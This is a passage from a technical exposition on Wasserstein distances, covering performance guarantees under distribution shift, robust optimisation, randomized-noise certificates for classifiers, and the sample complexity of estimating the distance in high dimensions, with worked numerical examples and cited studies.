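Developers of large language models often do not disclose what text the models were trained on. Even with full access to that text, W1 would be hard to interpret because the training data are so broad. For example, if the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and all the test data are at 50, W1 is 25, even though the training data include examples at or near 50. If the test data are at 110 instead, W1 is 60, but the nearest training example is only 10 away.

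For very broad training data, the mean distance from each test example to its nearest training example is therefore more informative. In the example, this distance is 0 for the test data at 50 and 10 for the test data at 110. It equals the smallest W1 that reweighting the training examples could give, so it ignores differences in proportion and measures only how new the test examples are.

An outsider can sometimes put an upper limit on this distance. If a model's training data are known to include a certain public collection, a test question can be no farther from the nearest training text than it is from the nearest text in that collection. The true distance may be much smaller, because the undisclosed data may contain a closer text or the question itself.

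Other reference data are useful for narrower questions. A company that adapts a language model to its customer emails can measure how far new emails are from the ones it used for this. The distance shows how much the company's task has changed, but not whether the new emails are unfamiliar to the model, whose original training data may have included similar text. The distance from an established benchmark shows how much a new test differs from one on which the model's score is known.

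An evaluator can check whether a test represents actual use by comparing it with a sample of real requests, without needing the training data, and can choose test questions that are close to that sample in W1. The Lipschitz bound then limits how far the model's average loss on the test can be from its average loss in use, regardless of what the model was trained on. Finding out whether the model answered from memory still requires some knowledge of the training data.

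## What does a limit on the distance guarantee about performance?

Suppose an evaluator has measured a model's loss on held-out examples from the training distribution P, and knows that the data in use, Q, lie within a Wasserstein distance r of P. Together, the measured loss and r limit how large the loss on Q can be, if the loss changes only gradually as an example changes.

### The Lipschitz bound

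The basic bound follows from the dual form of W1. The best transport plan moves examples a mean distance of W1, so a loss ℓ with Lipschitz constant L changes on average by at most L × W1:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell - \mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\big| \;\le\; L \times W_1(P,Q)$$

Suppose a linear model forecasts electricity demand from temperature, with a slope of 50 megawatts per degree, and the loss is the absolute error. If a temperature moves by one degree while the true demand stays the same, the error changes by at most 50 megawatts. A model with a mean error of 80 megawatts on P therefore has a mean error of at most 180 megawatts on any data within 2 degrees of P. Real demand also changes with temperature, so the forecasts might remain as good as before. The bound doesn't account for this because it is derived with each label fixed while its input moves.

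For neural networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Lipschitz constant becomes extremely large in deep networks. A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit for the whole network. If each of ten layers can triple a distance, the limit is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the bound then allows a W1 of only 0.001 to raise the loss by 59. The true constant may be much smaller than the product, but it is hard to compute. It also depends on the point in the input space where the network's output changes fastest, even if no data lie near that point.

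The bound gives no guarantee about accuracy. Each example counts as 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong, and this value jumps at the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L exists.

### The worst loss within a Wasserstein ball

The alternative is to look for the highest loss that any distribution in the Wasserstein ball can produce. This is an optimisation over infinitely many distributions, but it has a dual form with a single unknown number, λ:

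$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le r} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\ell(z) \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{ \lambda r^p + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\max_z \big[\ell(z)-\lambda\, d(x,z)^p\big] \Big\}$$

The maxima and the minimum may be limits that no single choice reaches. An adversary can move each example x to any point z, where it gains the loss at z minus a penalty of λ times d(x, z)^p.

Every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid upper limit on the mean loss for any Q in the ball. For any such Q, the best transport plan pairs training examples x with examples z from Q, and the mean loss on Q equals the mean of ℓ(z) − λd(x, z)^p plus λ times the mean of d(x, z)^p. The first mean is at most what it would be if each x were paired with the z that maximizes ℓ(z) − λd(x, z)^p, and the second is at most r^p. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell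 and Shen, 2026) gives conditions under which the best λ makes the limit exact. The main conditions are that the loss is bounded below and that d(x, x) = 0.

The Lipschitz bound is a special case of the formula. If p = 1 and the penalty per unit of distance is L, moving an example never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the adversary leaves every example in place and the formula becomes the loss on P plus Lr. W-infinity limits each example's movement separately, so there is no penalty. Each example moves to the point within distance r where the loss is highest, which is how researchers usually test a model against adversarial examples.

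Training a model to minimise this worst-case loss is called Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, gave an early version for neural networks, which fixes the penalty per unit of distance instead of the radius. The difficult part is finding the worst z, which Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, note has a simple solution only in special cases. If a search misses the worst z, the formula's result is too low and is no longer a guarantee.

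### An example with ten points

Worst-case accuracy depends only on how far each example is from the nearest input that the model misclassifies. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten equally weighted points that lie 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 from the decision boundary. A point that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

A W1 limit of 0.1 allows the ten points to move a total distance of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The adversary causes the most errors by moving the nearest points first. The four nearest points can change sides because their distances add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1, so the worst-case error is 40%.

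The dual gives the same answer. A point at distance dᵢ contributes 1 − λdᵢ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. At λ = 2, the four nearest points contribute 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the average over all ten points is 0.2. Adding λr = 0.2 gives 0.4. At λ = 1 or λ = 5, the formula gives 0.55, a valid but looser limit.

The same limit of 0.1 permits much less damage under the other orders:

| Limit of 0.1 on | What the adversary can spend | Points that change sides | Worst-case error |
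|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Distances that add up to 1 | The nearest four | 40% |
| W2 | Squared distances that add up to 0.1 | The nearest two and 5/9 of the third | 25.6% |
| W-infinity | At most 0.1 on each point | The nearest one | 10% |

Under W2, the adversary moves only part of the third point's mass. Choosing what to move is then a knapsack problem with divisible items, which is easy to solve by taking the items with the most value per unit of budget used until the budget runs out.

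The example also shows how quickly accuracy can fall. If no correctly classified point lies within a distance s of the boundary, creating an error means moving a point at least s, so a W1 limit of r can add at most r/s to the error rate. Without such a margin, small shifts can cause many more errors. When the distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, moving every point within t of the boundary across it requires an average movement of t²/2 over all points, so a limit of r allows an error rate of √(2r). That is 14% at r = 0.01 and still 1.4% at r = 0.0001. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proves that the effect on fairness also grows in proportion to √r for W1 when classifiers have no margin.

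### Attacks on image classifiers

The exact worst case requires the distance from each example to its nearest error, which is hard to find for a neural network. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, search for near errors instead. Their algorithm moves each correctly classified image in small steps towards several other classes until the network misclassifies it. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one to find a closer error. Finally, it allocates the distance budget across the whole dataset, as in the ten-point example.

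The distance between two images here is the largest change in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any attack tested, for one network on each of three standard photograph collections. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Dataset | Radius | No shift | W-infinity | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 85% | 56% | 25% | 13% |
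| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 53% | 25% | 3% | 0% |

When no image may change by more than a radius of 8/255 (about 3% of the colour scale), the CIFAR-10 network still classifies 56% of images correctly. When the limit applies only to the average change, accuracy falls to 13%, because the attack can leave images that are hard to attack unchanged and change others more. The true worst-case accuracy could be even lower, since an attack can miss the nearest error. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and cannot guarantee a minimum.

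Le and colleagues also show that worst-case loss can be a bad guide to worst-case accuracy. Developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose there are ten classes, and model A gives the correct class a probability of 11% and each of the others about 9.9% on every input the shift can produce. Model A is always right, but its loss is 2.21. On the same inputs, model B gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, so it is always wrong, even though its loss is 0.71.

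They prove that such reversals are possible at any radius for cross-entropy and several other common losses. In their attacks on trained CIFAR-10 networks, they also find pairs that rank in opposite orders by loss and by accuracy. A loss is certain to rank models correctly only if, for each label, it takes one value for every right answer and a higher value for every wrong answer, with the same gap for all labels. Such a loss is essentially the error rate. An evaluator who needs a guarantee about accuracy therefore has to bound accuracy directly.

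### A guarantee from random noise

Kumar and colleagues obtain such a guarantee for any classifier by adding random noise to its inputs. The noise makes the probability of a correct answer change gradually across the decision boundary instead of jumping. An input just on the correct side of a flat boundary gets the right answer slightly more than half the time, and one just on the wrong side slightly less than half. They later published this work at a conference as *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (2023).

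Let S(x) be the distribution of the noisy versions of input x, such as a Gaussian centred on x with standard deviation σ. The classifier sees one random draw from S(x) and answers as usual. Let a(x, y) be the probability that its answer is the correct label y. The method needs a function ψ that limits how much the noisy versions of two inputs can differ in total variation (TV):

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(S(x),S(z)\big) \;\le\; \psi\big(d(x,z)\big)$$

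The function ψ must be increasing and concave, which means that its graph never curves upwards. The ground metric makes the distance between two examples infinite if their labels differ, so a plan with a finite cost never changes a label. For every distribution Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ r, the result is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P\,a - \mathbb{E}_Q\,a\big| \;\le\; \psi(r)$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Take a transport plan with a mean distance of at most r. It pairs each example (x, y) from P with an example (z, y) from Q that has the same label.
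2. The probability of a correct answer is the probability that the noisy input falls where the classifier answers y. Between x and z, this probability differs by at most the total variation between S(x) and S(z), and so by at most ψ(d(x, z)).
3. Average over the pairs. For a concave function, the mean of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the mean distance (Jensen's inequality), which is at most ψ(r).

With Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance,

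$$\psi(r) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If σ = 1 and r = 0.5, ψ is about 0.197. A classifier with 90% accuracy under noise therefore keeps at least about 70% on every distribution within 0.5. At r = 1 the limit falls to 52%, and at r = 2 to 22%. For small shifts, ψ(r) is about 0.4r/σ, so noise gives accuracy a finite Lipschitz constant however steep the network is.

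More noise makes ψ smaller but also makes the classifier less accurate on unshifted data. In the ten-point example, if the boundary is flat and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on unshifted data falls from 100% to 83%. But ψ(0.1) is 0.08, so the guaranteed accuracy within a W1 of 0.1 is 75%, compared with 60% without noise.

The evaluator has to estimate the accuracy under noise from a sample, so Kumar and colleagues subtract a margin for sampling error. With 100,000 noisy samples, the calculation takes about 25 seconds and the result holds with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers the classifier with noise, which can give different answers to the same image, but not the original classifier.

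The guarantee also works in reverse, from shifted data to clean data. Some people try to make their published photographs useless for training by altering them slightly, so that a model trained on them looks accurate on the altered photographs but fails on ordinary ones. If the changes have a mean size of at most r, the accuracy of a classifier with noise on ordinary photographs is at least its accuracy on held-out altered ones minus ψ(r). In the experiments, noise brought the two accuracies close together but also lowered accuracy substantially.

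### Measuring the shift by colour or brightness

A limit on pixel distance guarantees little about accuracy under everyday changes to an image. Brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.1, as in the earlier example, moves it by 5.54. Even with σ = 1, which is very heavy noise for values between 0 and 1, ψ(5.54) is 0.994, so the guarantee allows accuracy to fall by 99 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues therefore define distance by the settings of an image transformation. For colour, the transformation multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then rescales the result so that the brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B) that turns one into the other, or infinity if no θ does. For example, doubling the red and halving the green moves an image by √2 ≈ 1.41, whatever the image's size.

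The random noise is now added to θ instead of the pixels. The proof still works because applying two transformations in a row has the same effect as applying one with their settings added together. One of the colour experiments used Gaussian noise with σ = 10, for which ψ(1.41) is 0.056, so doubling the red and halving the green in every image can lower performance by at most 5.6 percentage points. Such strong noise typically makes one colour hundreds of times brighter than the other two, so the network's inputs are nearly single-colour pictures.

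For brightness and saturation, they draw each of two settings uniformly at random between 0 and a, and define the distance as the sum of the sizes of the changes. This gives ψ(r) = min(r/a, 1). In one experiment they used a = 12, so a shift of 1.2 lowers performance by at most 10 percentage points.

The highest guarantees they state as numbers do not depend on the radius. To protect against changes of hue, they rotate each image's hues by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Two images that differ only in a hue rotation then have identical noisy versions, so ψ is 0 for a shift of any size. The guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9%. For colour shifts, showing the network one randomly chosen colour channel gave 87.1%. In both cases the network works without the information that the shift could change, so the guarantee would hold under any measure of distance.

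These figures date from 2022 and come from a ResNet-110, a 2015 design, so they do not show what a current model could achieve. They were still useful at the time, because under random colour, hue and brightness shifts the guaranteed minimum was often higher than the actual accuracy of an ordinary network trained without noise.

The infinite distances are a serious weakness in practice. A photograph taken under a different lamp also has different shadows and sensor noise, so no colour setting reproduces it exactly. Its distance from the original is infinite, and the guarantee doesn't apply, even if the two photographs look almost the same. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distance functions may not suit more complex changes, such as weather or facial expressions.

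### Fairness, prediction sets and diffusion models

Later work by Ehyaei and colleagues applies the same ideas to another measure of performance, how unfair a classifier could become. Their measures compare how often the classifier gives a favourable answer to two groups, such as men and women who repaid their loans. To widen the gap, an adversary moves narrowly rejected people in one group across the boundary to acceptance, and narrowly accepted people in the other group across it to rejection.

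If nobody moves further than r, the worst-case fairness gap between the two groups is at most the present gap plus the share of people within r of the decision boundary divided by the smaller group's share of the population. Fairness is therefore much harder to guarantee when one group is small. Suppose the present gap is 3 percentage points, 1% of people are within r of the boundary, and the smaller group is 10% of the population. The worst-case gap is then at most 3 + 1/0.1 = 13 points.

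In an experiment on home equity loan applications, researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 applicants, trained a classifier and computed the worst-case gap within a W2 distance of 0.01 from the sample. Over 10,000 repetitions, this worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset, as a safe estimate should be.

A prediction set is a list of labels, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", that should contain the correct one with a stated probability. To build it, developers score each label by how badly it fits the input and include every label that scores below a threshold. They set the threshold from the scores of correct labels in a calibration sample. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization for Uncertainty Quantification* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of raising the threshold for safety. Conformal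 prediction, the standard method, uses a higher percentile of the calibration scores. The Wasserstein method adds a margin to the threshold itself, and the researchers show that it also protects coverage, the probability of including the correct label, on every distribution in the ball.

Raising a threshold by a margin limits how much coverage a shift can remove. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of correct labels, their scores shift by a W1 of at most 0.01, and the developer raises the threshold by 0.2. A score that was below the old threshold has to rise by more than 0.2 to exceed the new one. At most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of the scores can rise that much, so coverage stays at 90% or more.

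Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each step uses the score function, which points towards more probable images. (It is unrelated to the scores in a prediction set.) In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) study how well a score function learned from one distribution works for another within a W2 distance r. Under their assumptions, the worst-case mean squared error has an upper limit with one part proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and another proportional to r², which does not depend on n.

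They also prove that no method can avoid an error proportional to r², so more data from the original distribution cannot remove it. A developer who wants to tolerate twice the shift must accept four times this part of the error. The square comes from the noise that diffusion adds during training. This noise turns two images a distance d apart into two overlapping Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, and the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²). The average of d² over the best plan is the squared W2. Because the divergence grows as σ shrinks, a shift has the largest effect in the last steps of generation, when little noise remains.

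### What the guarantees assume

Most of these guarantees for classifiers require labels to stay the same as inputs move. Le, Ehyaei, Kumar and their colleagues all enforce this by setting the distance between points with different labels to infinity. Ehyaei and colleagues show that this also fixes the proportions of the labels, and of the groups in a fairness audit. If a disease rises from 10% to 12% of patients, the new distribution is at an infinite distance from the old one and the guarantee no longer applies. An evaluator can instead compute separate guarantees for sick and healthy patients and average them, weighted by the new proportions.

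The guarantee can also allow for a small share of wrong or changed labels. If the inputs shift by at most r and a share s of the labels also changes, accuracy can fall by at most ψ(r) + s, because the label changes alone can alter accuracy by at most s. With 5% of labels changed, the guarantee of 70% becomes 65%.

The guarantee also requires the true shift to lie within the radius r. The theorems don't supply r, so evaluators have to choose it from other evidence, such as the distances between known hospitals. Unlabelled data from use can't confirm the choice, because the distance between the inputs alone is never greater than the distance that keeps labels fixed, and can be much smaller. For instance, if every label changes while the inputs stay the same, the input distance is 0, but a previously perfect classifier is now always wrong.

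The ball should also be centred on the training distribution, but evaluators usually have only a sample from it. Birrell and Shen study how much using the sample changes the lowest worst-case loss that training can reach at a fixed radius. They assume that labels stay fixed and that the loss is bounded and has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. Under these assumptions, the value calculated from the sample approaches the true value as the sample grows. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample value is too low by more than 0.02 plus an allowance for the complexity of the models is at most 0.03%.

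Because the radius is uncertain, a developer can publish the guaranteed accuracy as a curve over many radii. For the classifier with 90% accuracy and σ = 1, the guaranteed accuracy is 70% at a radius of 0.5 and 59% at 0.8. A hospital that finds its data are 0.8 away from the training data can then read its lower limit of 59% off the curve.

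## How well can the distance be estimated from high-dimensional samples?

A hospital can use such a curve to find its guaranteed accuracy only if it knows how far its data are from the training data. But it has only samples from the two distributions, and in high dimensions the distance between two sets of samples can be many times the distance between the distributions they were drawn from.

### Why the error shrinks so slowly

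Let P_n be the distribution that puts equal weight on each of n random examples from P. The distance W1(P, P_n) is then the error from using the sample in place of P. Richard Dudley showed in the late 1960s that if P is bounded and has a density in d dimensions, with d above 2, this error is on average proportional to

$$n^{-1/d}$$

Halving the error in d dimensions takes 2^d times as much data. This is 8 times as much in 3 dimensions, 1,024 times in 10 and about 10³⁰ times in 100.

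Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, give a short covering argument for why the error cannot be smaller. Suppose P is spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each of the n sample points. The balls have a total volume of at most n v ε^d, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Choose ε so that this total is one half:

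$$\varepsilon = (2nv)^{-1/d}$$

At least half of P's mass is then outside all the balls. Any transport plan has to move that mass at least ε to reach a sample point, so W1 is at least ε/2. With a million points in 100 dimensions, ε is 2.15 and W1 is at least 1.08. This bound holds for any n points, random or not, so even the best placement has an error of this order.

Random points come close to this limit. To see why, cut the cube into boxes with sides of length 2^(−k), which gives 2^(kd) boxes. By chance, the sample has too many points in some boxes and too few in others, and the mismatch adds up to about √(2^(kd)/n) of the mass. Moving that mass to nearby boxes costs about 2^(−k) per unit, so the total cost at this box size is about

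$$2^{-k}\sqrt{2^{kd}/n} = \frac{2^{k(d/2-1)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In one dimension, the largest boxes contribute most to the error, which is of order n^(−1/2) for n samples. In d > 2 dimensions, most of the error comes from the smallest boxes, which hold about one sample each, and it is of order n^(−1/d).

*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) extended such bounds to every order p and every sample size. For bounded data, the error in W_p shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) when d is above 2p, and as n^(−1/(2p)) when d is below 2p. According to *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk, 2022), no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors in high dimensions without further assumptions about the distributions.

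### The same-distribution baseline

Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions lie about √2000 ≈ 44.72 apart, because their squared distance is about 2 per dimension. Nearly all pairs are close to this value, with a standard deviation of about 1. If one draw instead comes from a Gaussian whose mean is shifted by 1, the typical distance becomes √2001 ≈ 44.73, although the true W2 between the two distributions is 1.

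The best matching favors pairs of points that happen to be close, but few such pairs exist. With 1,000 points in each sample, the test point nearest to a typical training point is about 42 away, so the same-distribution baseline is also about 42. The shift raises the empirical distance by only about 0.01, which is less than the chance variation of about 0.02 from one pair of samples to the next.

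Weed and Bach prove that the empirical distance stays very close to its own average, so an evaluator who repeats the calculation with fresh samples will get about 42 every time and may mistake this consistency for accuracy. The error also affects test design. If the true W1 between the two sources is 1, an evaluator who wants a mixed test set at a distance of 0.5 should draw half of it from the far source. An evaluator who used 42 instead of 1 would draw only 1.2% from that source, and the test set would be 0.012 away.

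The empirical W1 is, on average, at least as large as the true W1, because the function that best separates the two distributions separates the samples equally well on average, and another function may separate them better. A small empirical distance is therefore good evidence of a small shift, but a large one may come almost entirely from finite sampling.

### Shuffling the samples

An evaluator can measure the baseline by shuffling:

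1. Compute the distance between the training sample and the test sample.
2. Pool the two samples, shuffle them and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, and check whether the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If nothing has shifted, the original division is equivalent to a random one, so its distance exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any measure of distance, provided the original division is counted among the shuffled ones. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, checked the false alarm rate with pairs of 50-point samples from one 60-dimensional Gaussian. It was between 4.8% and 5.0% in three settings, each with 2,000 trials.

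Shuffling assumes that the examples are independent. The windows in the mine recordings overlap, for example, so shuffling single windows would put near-copies in both groups and make the baseline too low. An evaluator should shuffle whole recordings instead.

The test shows whether a shift exists but not how large it is. In the Gaussian example, subtracting the baseline from the empirical distance gives about 0.01, while the true distance is 1. Subtracting the squared baseline from the squared empirical distance gives 1 on average, but only because every part of the distribution moved by the same amount.

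### When the rate is better than it looks

**The data may have fewer dimensions than the space around them.** Real photographs probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. Weed and Bach show that how fast the estimation error shrinks depends on this smaller, intrinsic dimension. If it is 10, the error with n samples shrinks like n^(−1/10), however many pixels the photographs have.

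The distance is also easier to estimate when the data lie in tight clusters. Data in m small clusters behave almost like m single points, so the error falls like √(m/n) with sample size n, until n is large enough for the shape of each cluster to matter. For example, if the data lie in 10 clusters of radius 0.001, in a space where no two points are more than 1 apart, Weed and Bach's bound on the average W1 error is 12√(10/n) for samples of up to 2.5 million, in any number of dimensions. This gives a bound of 0.038 for a sample of a million points.

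The baseline itself provides an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. If it is proportional to n^(−1/d), the dimension follows from how much it falls when the samples grow by a factor α:

$$d \approx \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(\text{baseline at } n) - \log(\text{baseline at } \alpha n)}$$

If samples four times as large lower the baseline from 10 to 8, the estimated intrinsic dimension is log 4 / log 1.25 ≈ 6.2. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances* (Block, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tests this method on samples of 32 to 2,048 images of the handwritten digit 7. The baseline should fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the sample grows. With Euclidean distances it did not, so the samples were too small for the formula. Measuring distance along the surface of the data, in steps between neighbouring images, gave a much straighter line. The sample size the method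 needs also grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, and noise that pushes the data off the surface raises the estimate.

**W2 is easier to estimate when the two distributions are far apart.** In the Gaussian example, suppose the mean moves by 100 instead of 1. The squared empirical distance is then about 42² + 100², so the empirical W2 is about 108, and the baseline of 42 adds only 8 to the true distance. Hundrieser and colleagues report that the error in W2 shrinks like n^(−2/d) when d is above 4 and the true distance stays above some fixed value. Halving the error in 10 dimensions then takes 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. The general rate for W1 does not improve this way. Small shifts remain the hardest to measure, and evaluators are also most likely to overlook them.

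**One distribution may be simpler than the other.** Hundrieser and colleagues prove that the simpler distribution determines how fast the estimation error shrinks as the sample size n grows. Suppose one distribution lies on a flat plane and the other fills the space around it. For squared distances, the best plan first projects every point straight onto the plane and then matches points within the plane. The first step is easy to estimate, so only the two-dimensional matching is difficult. If one distribution consists of finitely many points, the error in the transport cost shrinks like n^(−1/2), whatever the other looks like. This helps little when the training and test data are both photographs, because they are then about equally complex.

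### Remedies that measure something else

The other way to avoid the slow rate is to replace the Wasserstein distance with a quantity that is easier to estimate. The table compares the main options. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the computing times for exact matching, Sinkhorn's algorithm and sorting.

| Method | What it measures | Error with n examples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
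| Exact W1 | The mean distance moved | n^(−1/d) for d above 2 | About n³ |
| Sliced distance | The average distance along random directions | n^(−1/2) | n log n for each direction |
| Entropic (Sinkhorn) cost | The cost of a plan forced to spread its mass | n^(−1/2), but worse for smaller penalties | n² log n |
| Gaussian smoothing | The distance after adding noise to both sides | n^(−1/2), times a factor that can grow exponentially with d | Impractical in high dimensions |
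| Fitted Gaussians | Differences in mean and covariance | n^(−1/2), once n is well above d | nd² + d³ |
| A single feature | W1 for that feature | n^(−1/2) | n log n |
| A subspace of k dimensions | W1 within the subspace | n^(−1/k) for k above 2 | About n³ |

### Sliced distances

The sliced distance, which Krzakala and colleagues used for their mass spectra, can detect shifts that a comparison of single features misses. In the earlier example with training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and test points (0, 1) and (1, 0), each feature had the same values in both datasets. Projected onto the diagonal, however, the training points are at 0 and 1.41 and the test points are both at 0.71, so W1 in that direction is 0.71.

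Sliced W2 is smaller than W2 because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given shift. In 1,000 dimensions, moving the mean by 1 gives a sliced W2 of only 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03. Multiplying by √d corrects this for a shift in the mean, but no single multiplier works for every kind of shift.

The sliced distance never exceeds the Wasserstein distance, but it can be far smaller. For two distributions in a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions with a W1 of 0.1, the sliced distance can be of the order of 0.1¹⁰. The max-sliced distance, which uses the single direction with the largest difference, can be of the order of 0.1⁶. Both figures leave out constants that depend on the dimension. The first limit comes from earlier work by Carlier, Figalli, Mérigot and Wang, and Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026) prove the second in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced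 Wasserstein distances*.

One example consists of many thin disks that face in different directions, with the two distributions differing only across the thickness of each disk. A projection shows this difference clearly only for disks nearly perpendicular to its direction, and there are only a few of those for any direction. Real data are unlikely to have this structure, but the example proves that a small sliced distance does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance. An evaluator therefore should not use the sliced distance as the radius in a performance guarantee.

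For detecting shifts, recent comparisons favour slicing but not in every case. Tran and Schreuder compared a sliced test with MMD under several kernels:

- **A change in spread.** In 60 dimensions, two features had 2.7 times their original standard deviation. The sliced test did about as well as MMD with its two best kernels.
- **A ball and its surface.** In five dimensions, one sample filled a ball and the other lay on the surface. The sliced test was much better than MMD with a Gaussian kernel but not as good as MMD with a Laplace kernel.
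- **A change in the mean.** The sliced test did worse than MMD with all three kernels tested. More random directions helped but took longer.

The theory suggests that the number of directions should be proportional to the sample size, which brings the computing time close to that of MMD.

Slicing can also speed up the estimation of the full distance. *Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2025) describes variants that match points by their order along one direction but measure the distance between matched points in the full space. The result can't be less than the empirical Wasserstein distance, because the matching is a valid transport plan. The ordinary sliced distance and this result therefore bound the empirical distance from below and above, but they don't remove the baseline.

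### Entropic regularisation

The entropy penalty that speeds up matching also makes the resulting regularized distance easier to estimate. It stops the transport plan from adapting to the exact positions of the sample points, which cause most of the error. In *Smooth p-Wasserstein Distance*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Kato (2021) cite results showing that the estimation error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2) when the data are bounded and the cost is smooth.

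The entropic cost between a distribution and itself is positive because the penalty forces the plan to spread its mass, so the cost is not a distance. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself. In the Gaussian example with squared distances, a very large penalty forces the plan to pair every training point equally with every test point. The cost is then 2,001 between the two distributions and 2,000 between each distribution and itself, so the Sinkhorn divergence is 2,001 − 1,000 − 1,000 = 1, which is the correct squared W2.

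But with a penalty this large, the divergence measures only the difference in means. A smaller penalty captures more of the shape of each distribution but brings back the sampling error. Berthet and colleagues also found that the correction works better when they compute each self-cost from two independent samples, which doubles the data needed.

### Gaussian smoothing

Another option is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions and measure the distance between the noisy versions. Nietert and colleagues prove that, for data without heavy tails, the error from using n samples then shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. They also point out that the factor multiplying this rate must, in general, grow exponentially with the dimension, so the error may still be large at any sample size an evaluator could collect.

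Smoothing never increases the distance, and the most it can remove from W_p is

$$2\sigma\sqrt{d+2p+2}$$

For W2 in 1,000 dimensions with σ = 0.1, the bound on the gap between the smoothed and true distances is 6.3, so this bound would still allow a true distance of up to 6.3 when the smoothed distance is 0. As σ grows, the smoothed distance retains only the difference in means. It is also hard to compute, because the standard method of sampling the noise needs exponentially many draws. Nietert and colleagues computed it directly only in up to five dimensions.

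### Fitted Gaussians

The Fréchet distance keeps only the mean and covariance of each sample and applies the formula for W2 between two Gaussians. The Gaussian example shows why this can help. With 1,000 points in each sample, the squared distance between the two sample means is about 2 without the shift and 3 with it, and chance moves these figures by only about 0.1. The shift is therefore clear from the sample means, although it barely affected the empirical Wasserstein distance. A baseline is still necessary because the squared distance is about 2 even without a shift.

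Estimating covariances takes much more data than estimating means. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual version for images, is the squared Fréchet distance between Gaussians fitted to vectors of 2,048 features from Inception, an image classifier. Each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries, and it is singular if the sample has 2,048 images or fewer. Users typically compute FID from 10,000 to 50,000 images.

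The Fréchet distance also misses every difference beyond the mean and covariance. Suppose half of the training data are at −1 and half at 1, while one eighth of the test data are at −2, three quarters at 0 and one eighth at 2. Both datasets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0, but W1 is 1 because every point has to move by 1.

Berthet and colleagues propose replacing FID with a sliced W2 on the same features. They tested how often each measure wrongly placed a second sample of real images, the same-distribution baseline, at least as far from the real images as generated images were. The sliced measure reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. At their recommended sample sizes (5,000 for the sliced measure and 50,000 for FID), the sliced measure was also more than 100 times faster to compute.

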